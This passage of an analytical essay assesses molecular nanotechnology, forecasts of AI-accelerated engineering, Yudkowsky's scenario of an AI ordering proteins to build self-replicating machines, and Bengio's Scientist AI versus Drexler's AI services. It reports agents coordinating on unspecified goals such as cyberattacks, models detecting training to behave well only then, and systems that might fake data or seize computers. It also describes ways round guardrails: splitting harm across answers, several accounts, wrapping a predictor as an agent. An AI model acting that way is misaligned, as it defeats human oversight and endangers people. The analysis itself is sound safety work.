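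He also admitted that he had not tried to solve the practical problems. He first thought liquefying hydrogen would be easy, but by the end of his life he had decided hydrogen was unsuitable. The first satellite went up in 1957 on a rocket that burned kerosene, and hydrogen engines first flew successfully in 1963. The calculation correctly showed that spaceflight was possible, but not when it would happen or how to build a working engine.

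### Machines that position molecules

Drexler compares his proposal to those early studies of spaceflight. He proposes building machines a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) across that would hold reactive molecules and press them together exactly where a new chemical bond should form, a process called mechanosynthesis. Larger machines would join the pieces into bigger ones, in stages, inside a desk-sized factory that would produce finished objects with nearly every atom in its planned place.

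In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler (2013) bases the proposal on familiar principles. Living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosomes that assemble proteins. Smaller machines also complete each motion in less time. An arm moving at one metre per second crosses a metre in a second but a micrometre in a millionth of a second, so a factory with parts a million times smaller could make about a million times as much per kilogram of machinery.

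Drexler makes the detailed case in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the book's claims, which include assembling a kilogram of products in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours) and factories that can double their number in the same time.

Heat is an obvious problem, because it makes every small part shake. The typical sideways movement of an arm's tip is

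σ = √(k_B T / s),

where T is the temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre shakes by about 0.064 nanometres, and misses its target by more than 0.1 nanometres about 12% of the time. With ten times the stiffness it shakes by 0.02 nanometres and misses by that much about once in a million tries. This is why Drexler's designs use stiff materials similar to diamond.

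Bonding provides another margin for error. Because a bond either forms or doesn't, a small error in position need not carry over to the next step, much as a computer treats a slightly low voltage as a 0 or 1. Drexler also relies on spare parts to take over from broken ones.

### Fingers, water and a short list of reactions

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) published the two men's exchange of letters. Smalley had argued that a machine placing atoms one by one would need several tiny fingers to control all the atoms involved in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit and the atoms would stick to them.

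Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. The machine would hold a whole molecule, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours during the reaction, as they do in an enzyme. Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water, and that living things can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes and would work more like conveyor belts and robot arms. Keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions, and if a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer could choose a different reaction.

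Smalley's last and best argument was that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the intended one. He suspected that the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list". Drexler's answer depends on there being enough alternatives to choose from, and only experiments can show whether there are.

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has now done some of those experiments. The team includes Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have advocated this kind of manufacturing for decades. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they place pairs of carbon atoms on silicon at 4 degrees above absolute zero:

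1. They remove two hydrogen atoms from the silicon surface, leaving two reactive spots.
2. They take a molecule that carries a carbon pair and strip off the iodine atom that protects it.
3. They bring the surface and the molecule together in steps of 0.05 nanometres until a bond forms.
4. They pull the two apart. The carbon pair breaks off the molecule and stays on the silicon.

The team drew an X with 18 carbon atoms and also extended carbon pairs into chains of four. The four steps to make two such chains side by side worked 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time, so the whole eight-atom sequence would finish without a mistake about 70% of the time.

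These results refute the strongest form of Smalley's objection, since the chemistry worked without fingers, enzymes or water. But there are still few reliable reactions, and the sequences of reactions are still short. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, a hundred steps in a row would succeed about once in 1,400 tries. Rintamaki describes the robot arm in *Nanosystems* as having four million atoms. Error correction would help, and the company has started with a simple form of it, removing stray silicon atoms.

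### Allowed by physics, with no known way to build it

In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the physicist Richard Jones calls Drexler's *Nanosystems* careful and finds no obvious breach of physical law in it. But he objects that many vital parts are still "black boxes", whose function Drexler describes without a full design. Jones also thinks advocates underestimate how strongly small surfaces attract one another and how much random thermal motion disturbs them, especially outside a cold vacuum. Rintamaki replies that *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with several of these worries, including positional uncertainty and error correction.

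Jones's other objection, that nobody knows how to get from present tools to the first factory, is harder to answer. Drexler would start with proteins and other soft molecules in water and use them to build progressively stiffer machines. Jones finds the step from soft to hard materials unclear. Freitas and Merkle prefer to start with diamond-like structures. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle founded, the first known attempt to describe a full experimental path to a working nanofactory appeared in 2025, 33 years after *Nanosystems*.

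Rintamaki divides the path into five milestones: any mechanosynthesis at all, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, a machine that builds other machines, and an object large enough to see. Researchers have reached the first milestone, and the carbon chains are a small step towards the second. Nobody has made a motor by mechanosynthesis.

Known physics seems to allow a nanofactory, unlike a perpetual-motion machine, but nobody can build one yet. Tsiolkovskiy's rocket was in the same position when it had no engine. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed or error rates of such factories, and recommended experiments. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson agrees that physics allows full nanotechnology but points out that this is little help in predicting when it will arrive. In 2013 he guessed that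 it was one to three centuries away. According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler predicted in 1986 that such machines would exist within 30 years, which proved too early.

AI could shorten these estimates. Drexler (2024) argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that protein design was the obstacle on the path he proposed in 1981, and that programs such as AlphaFold have removed it. He still expects a long chain of developments through several generations of materials and devices, and thinks "design will again be the bottleneck, and AI will again set the pace".

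The claim about proteins is largely right for simple proteins, as the successful binders from Claude and GPT-6.2 show. But a protein that sticks to a target is much simpler than a protein machine that positions other molecules. The claim that design will be the bottleneck is doubtful, because the Ottawa team needed hundreds of attempts just to measure how often its reactions worked. An AI system could suggest better molecules, but somebody would still have to make them and test them in a microscope.

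### Epoch AI's missing estimates

Some forecasts skip over these difficulties. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra as thinking that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop things like molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft approaching the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI could improve very quickly once it automates AI research. But it argues that forecasters have modelled how capable AI will become and have rarely worked out how hard particular technologies are to build. It proposes a method with three steps:

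1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State assumptions about the AI, such as how many systems there are, how fast they work and what machines they can control.
3. Estimate how long they would take or what resources they would need.

If AI systems ran the microscopes without mistakes and each microscope placed one pair of atoms every ten minutes, one microscope would need 38 years to place the two million pairs in the four-million-atom arm. A thousand microscopes working on separate pieces would need two weeks, plus the time to join the pieces. This estimate is crude, since the ten minutes is a guess and nobody knows how to join the pieces. Even so, it shows that the number of microscopes and the error rate could matter more than how clever the AI is.

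Epoch AI answers three objections to its proposal, including the objection that people have already done this work. It replies that most of them have estimated economic growth, from which we may learn little about a particular technology, or have compared machines with fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. Earlier exploratory engineering rarely included assumptions about AI.

Another objection is that the future is too uncertain. Epoch AI responds by pointing to Tsiolkovskiy and to Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed communication satellites about 19 years early. It admits that it selected these examples and that the record might look much worse with all the failures included. This is a serious weakness, because without the failures nobody can say how often such calculations are right.

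The remaining objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI suggests starting with a billion AI systems that each match top human experts. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter systems could too. If they couldn't, the argument would narrow to what smarter systems could do that these couldn't. This approach helps, but failing to find a route proves much less than finding one.

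### Solar power built by robots

The only public example Epoch AI could find is by Damon Binder, who studies risks from AI and biology at the funder Coefficient Giving. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder asks how quickly robots could expand a solar power system if they built it to reproduce as fast as possible. The basic quantity is the energy payback time, how long a system must run to produce the energy it took to build.

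Binder's panel is a thin plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and staple down. It lasts one year instead of 25, which saves most of the material. With batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system takes 900,000 joules to build for each watt it delivers. A watt is one joule per second, so the system delivers as much energy as it took to build in 900,000 seconds, or about 10.4 days. Nearly two thirds of the energy used to build it goes into cables, converters and power lines.

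If the system put all its energy into copying itself, it could double in no less than

10.4 × ln 2 ≈ 7.2 days.

Counting the energy needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and counting delays in processing and construction raises it to 16. Across several designs and a range of transport delays, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

This is a limit on speed, and Binder does not predict that the economy will reach it. Chips and robots have longer supply chains and could slow everything else down. One catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would have to last a year. The panels would also use up today's known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings above the world's present power supply, though Binder thinks other sources or designs could overcome this shortage.

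The estimate also helps in judging nanotechnology. Tiny machines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still need batteries and cables, so Binder expects their energy supply to take weeks to double. If they did everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days. Even if a nanofactory could copy itself in three hours, its power supply would therefore soon limit its growth.

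### A decisive technology from few experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superhuman AI, gave the best-known version of the nanotechnology threat model in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. In this scenario, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. Someone who doesn't know who is behind the request mixes the proteins, which assemble themselves into a simple nanofactory. That factory builds tougher machines, which copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread unnoticed and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, because a superintelligence might think of something better.

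The scenario depends on several separate premises, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Premise | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Physics allows tiny machines that copy themselves from sunlight and air | Strong for living cells, some of which double in a couple of hours; none yet for tougher artificial machines |
| An AI system can get proteins made without its own laboratory | Good, since companies made all 1,320 of Claude's protein designs from computer files, though suppliers can screen orders |
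| Proteins can assemble into a factory that builds tougher machines | None so far, and Drexler expects several generations of devices in between |
| Calculation can replace nearly all the experiments | Mixed |
| Nobody notices in time to stop it | Depends mostly on how many experiments and how much equipment the project needs |

The number of experiments matters most, because each one takes time and could attract attention. Suppose the path to the finished machine has ten stages, and the design at each stage has the same probability of working on the first try. If that probability is 95%, all ten designs work on the first try about 60% of the time. If it is 50%, they all do so about 0.1% of the time.

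Testing ten independent options at once at every stage, as in Drexler's example of the machine with five subsystems, would raise that 0.1% to 99% in only ten rounds. But this would take 100 experiments, and related designs often fail together, as Claude's designs did against one bacterial protein.

AlphaFold is the best evidence that AI can predict molecular structures well enough to skip experiments, since it often replaces months of laboratory work with a short calculation. But it learned from an archive of measured protein structures, and no similar archive exists for the machines proposed in molecular nanotechnology because nobody has built them.

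The Ottawa experiments test prediction where there is no archive. When the tool pulls away from the silicon, either of two bonds could break, and the carbon stays behind only if the right one does. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the two bonds were nearly equal in strength, with the wrong one slightly weaker, yet the right one usually broke in the experiments. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that the same tool left its carbon behind on bare silicon in 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead.

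Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool to remove silicon every time. They replaced a germanium atom with carbon, which forms a stronger bond, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. This is good evidence for Drexler's approach of choosing designs with a wide margin, so that calculation errors do not matter. But the team already had the results of hundreds of earlier attempts, and the task was to remove atoms rather than build a machine.

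Yudkowsky could reply that human difficulties are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. That reply is stronger here than for discovering an unknown law, because the known equations of quantum mechanics already determine which bond will break. But the computing power needed to solve them exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so designers have to use approximations. A superhuman system might find much better approximations, but it would have to compare them with measurements to know where they fail.

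The evidence supports the claims that physics allows very powerful small machines and that an AI system could order some of the parts. It does not yet support the claim that a designer could turn those parts into a decisive technology with only a few experiments. The danger would grow if AI systems controlled large automated laboratories, because they could run thousands of tests and would not need to predict the results as accurately.

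AI could also give one country a decisive lead without any new technology. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year using the production methods of 2017. A country two years ahead would then make four times as many goods, including weapons, as its rival. But getting started would take several years, and other governments could see the factories being built.

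## Two proposals for limiting AI to one kind of work

An AI system that controlled its own laboratory could design something, test it and build it without a person making any decisions. Two well-known safety proposals would prevent this by limiting what AI does, but they set different limits. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants AI that explains the world and leaves action to people. Drexler would also let AI design and build things, but as separate, bounded tasks, with people choosing among the results.

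### A scientist with no goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that to escape human control, an AI system needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals, meaning that it prefers some outcomes to others. Their proposed Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by answering questions.

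It would consist of a world model, which generates theories of cause and effect, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The world model weights each theory by

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory).

The last term favours simple theories. It halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so a theory that is ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely. The inference machine then averages over the theories:

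P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data).

If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that a battery will catch fire, the average of their predictions still reflects the risk of fire. An ordinary neural network might settle on the other theory and predict no fire. There are far too many theories to calculate the full average, so a neural network would approximate it. More computing power should bring its answers closer to the correct probabilities.

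Today's chatbots learn by imitating people, who have goals, and from rewards for answers that people like. Bengio thinks both can give a model goals nobody intended. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method meant to avoid this. It begins with contextualization, which turns an advertiser's sentence "this battery is safe" into the fact that the advertiser said so on a certain date. The system treats whether the battery is safe as a separate question, which it answers by looking for the best explanation of the claim and all the other evidence.

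Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it never scores the predictor by what happens after people use its answers. Suppose the predictor forecasts that a battery company will collapse, and the forecast comes true because it scares off the investors. Training that counted this as a success would teach the predictor to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

Finally, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

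### How strong the safety argument is

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, in June 2025 to build this system. Its main result so far is a bound in the 2026 paper:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If untrained, randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many wrong safety judgements that fit together. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

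They illustrate this with a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, it might have to pass 100 dangerous replies for each of them, or 10,000 in all. If only one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, but the tiny share does depend on that assumption. A single mistaken belief, such as that it is harmless for users to depend on the chatbot, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 100 had learned that belief, the share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. They also leave out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and any agent that somebody builds on top of the predictor, and they set requirements for contextualization without giving a finished algorithm.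 The paper gives good reason to build and test such a predictor, but it can't yet show that one would be safe.

LawZero has also published an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could easily detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, and often identified perfectly which sentence they had disturbed. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained and behave well only then.

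LawZero now has far more money for such work. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the two governments will provide C$300 million, which will help pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada.

### Services instead of a single agent

Drexler's proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) starts from how people already make and use AI. It describes comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each perform some task, such as translating a text or designing a part. One of the services is developing new services. A society that could quickly get a system for any new task would have everything people expect from a general AI agent without needing one. Since AI research is also a set of tasks, services could speed it up without any system rewriting itself. In slides from the same year, *The Comprehensive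 AI Services framework*, Drexler calls the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

The limit applies to the system's task, not to what it knows. A translation service may need to know a lot about the world, but its job ends when it has translated the text.

Drexler would treat advice the same way. An adviser rewarded for good results has a reason to manipulate clients into following its advice. He would have the adviser estimate the result of each option, without rewarding it based on which one the client picks. He concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing.

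Drexler's later essay *The Platform* is about implementation capacity, people's ability to achieve broad goals by creating and using complex systems. Drexler divides this work into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation, and expects AI to speed up all five. Writing a plan that covers decades would still be a bounded task, because it ends when the plan is finished. Drexler expects people to treat plans like AI-generated images, comparing many and discarding most.

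### The same battery from both systems

Suppose a company wants to store solar power in a battery that costs half as much as today's and lasts 5,000 charges. It has a cheap electrode material that wears out too soon.

With a Scientist AI, the company would begin by asking why. The numbers here are invented. The system gives a 60% probability that the material cracks as it swells during charging, and 40% that the liquid in the cell corrodes it. A protective coating would have a 10% chance of solving the problem if the cause is cracking, and 80% if it is corrosion. The overall chance that the coating works is therefore

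0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38.

The company then asks which experiment would teach it the most. The system suggests leaving charged cells on a shelf for a month, because corrosion continues there while cracking mostly needs repeated charging. Suppose the cells have a 90% chance of losing capacity if the cause is corrosion and a 10% chance if it is cracking. If they lose capacity, the probability of corrosion rises to 86% and the coating's chance of working rises to 70%. If they don't, the coating's chance falls to 15%. People run the test and decide whether to make the coating.

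With AI services, the company would describe what it wants, and one service would turn that into a specification. A design service might propose 500 combinations of materials and coatings, while other services would estimate their cost and look for fire risks. People would choose ten for prototypes. Development services would test and adjust these, and production services would design the factory's machines. Drexler gives the example of an assembly machine that makes more than 300 million units of one product a year and can do nothing else. People would decide whether to build the factory, and a monitoring service would later report which batteries were failing.

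| | Scientist AI | AI services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals | Only the company has them | The company sets the main goal, and each service has a narrow one |
| Actions | People do the tests and the building | Services can run tests, machines and deliveries |
| Human decisions | What to ask, which experiment to run, what to make | The specification, the shortlist, the factory |
| Where a theory becomes a design | When somebody picks a coating on the strength of an answer | In the design service, which may not need a new theory |

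The services might find a working coating without anyone learning why the old material failed. The Scientist AI would produce an explanation that might also help with other batteries, but the company would have to do more of the work.

### When answers become designs

The company could get a design from the Scientist AI by writing a short program that queries it about 1,000 coatings in turn and keeps the one most likely to work. The inference machine would have no goal and would answer every question honestly, but the program would still be using it to design a battery.

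The same program could search for a weapon. Bengio and colleagues accept that somebody could use a Scientist AI to design a bioweapon, and they rely on the guardrail, security measures and law to prevent it. The guardrail has a weakness that the 2026 paper points out: many answers that are each acceptable could add up to serious harm. Suppose that each answer may raise the odds of a disaster by at most 5%, and that the effects multiply. After 100 answers the odds could be

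1.05^100 ≈ 131

times as high, which would turn a 1% chance into about 57%. The paper suggests a fixed budget of risk for all the answers together. If the odds may only double over 100 answers, each answer may raise them by just 0.7%. A limit that strict would probably block many harmless answers, and a person with several accounts might get several budgets.

Choosing experiments is also close to acting. Bengio and colleagues would have the system rank experiments by how much uncertainty each is likely to remove, as Auto-Psych did with questions for volunteers, and people would carry them out. Such a ranking doesn't favour one state of the world over another. A system looking for information could still tamper with the source of that information, so they would exclude such tampering from the experiments it may consider. They worry more about requests for whole plans. The plan most likely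 to produce a cheap battery might include hiding the fire tests from a regulator.

A user could turn the predictor into an agent by asking what an agent with a certain goal would do next, taking that action, and adding the result to the next question. Bengio and colleagues describe this method themselves. Although the predictor keeps no memory between questions, the user's program can store the earlier results.

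### When services act together

People could connect services in the same way. A company could write a program that accepts the top-ranked battery design, orders the materials and starts the next stage. This would remove the human choices that Drexler relies on without changing any of the services.

Services might also start working together without anyone intending it. Drexler argues that a system of many services is not equivalent to a single agent, and that collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt. A design service and a fire-safety service built by different teams would have little reason to help each other deceive the company. But Drexler says that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need more study, and that services could help people build dangerous agents.

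The argument about collusion is weaker now that companies use one general model for many kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra redesigned a stent and also broke into a test network. If copies of it check its designs, they may share its mistakes. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio wrote that agents in recent incidents had coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. Those agents were not the bounded services that Drexler recommends, but the incidents give reason to doubt that collusion will be easy to avoid.

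### Whether competition favours agents

In 2019 Drexler argued that general agents offered no compelling value over services, and that competition gave people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Bengio and colleagues instead expected companies and countries under pressure to choose more autonomous systems. Their prediction has been more accurate so far, since the leading AI companies have made agents a central product.

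Drexler's point about strategic decisions has held up better, and the battery example suggests why. If a person takes a day to approve each test, a 30-day shelf test takes 31 days, only 3% longer. With the same delay, a one-minute software test would take 1,441 minutes. Competition will therefore probably push people out of fast digital work, such as AI research and hacking, long before it pushes them out of decisions about factories. However, an agent can do a lot of damage in fast digital work without making any decision that its owner would call strategic.

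Bengio responds to competition by offering the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' agents. The 2025 paper requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero would have to keep up with companies that spend far more. LawZero is also moving towards agents itself. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes "agentic extensions" of the predictor as LawZero's current direction of research. In these extensions, separate code that people can inspect would take the actions. The safety argument for the predictor doesn't cover such a system, so LawZero will need a new argument.

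### Whether explaining is safer than designing

If a Scientist AI turned out to be safe, this would be mostly because of how LawZero had trained it, since explaining is not safer in itself. Engineers could train a program the same way to predict how long a battery design will last, even though the program would be used only for design. A system rewarded for making scientific discoveries would have a goal and might pursue it by faking data or seizing computers for its experiments.

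Discoveries aren't always safer than designs either. A mathematical discovery such as a fast method for breaking a cipher could expose millions of people's messages, while the design of a new battery coating could do little harm.

Safety depends more on a system's goals, who can use it, what it can control and who checks the results than on which kind of work it does. Bengio's proposal deals mainly with goals. It does much less about access, because an honest predictor can help a criminal as much as a chemist unless the guardrail stops it from answering. Drexler's proposal relies on people checking at several stages, so it gives little protection once somebody automates those stages.

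The two proposals would work well together. Services could design the battery, a Scientist AI could estimate its fire risk, and a person could decide whether to build it. But as with the models that score protein designs, the Scientist AI's check would add little if both systems had learned from the same data, such as records of tests too short to reveal a fault that appears after five years.
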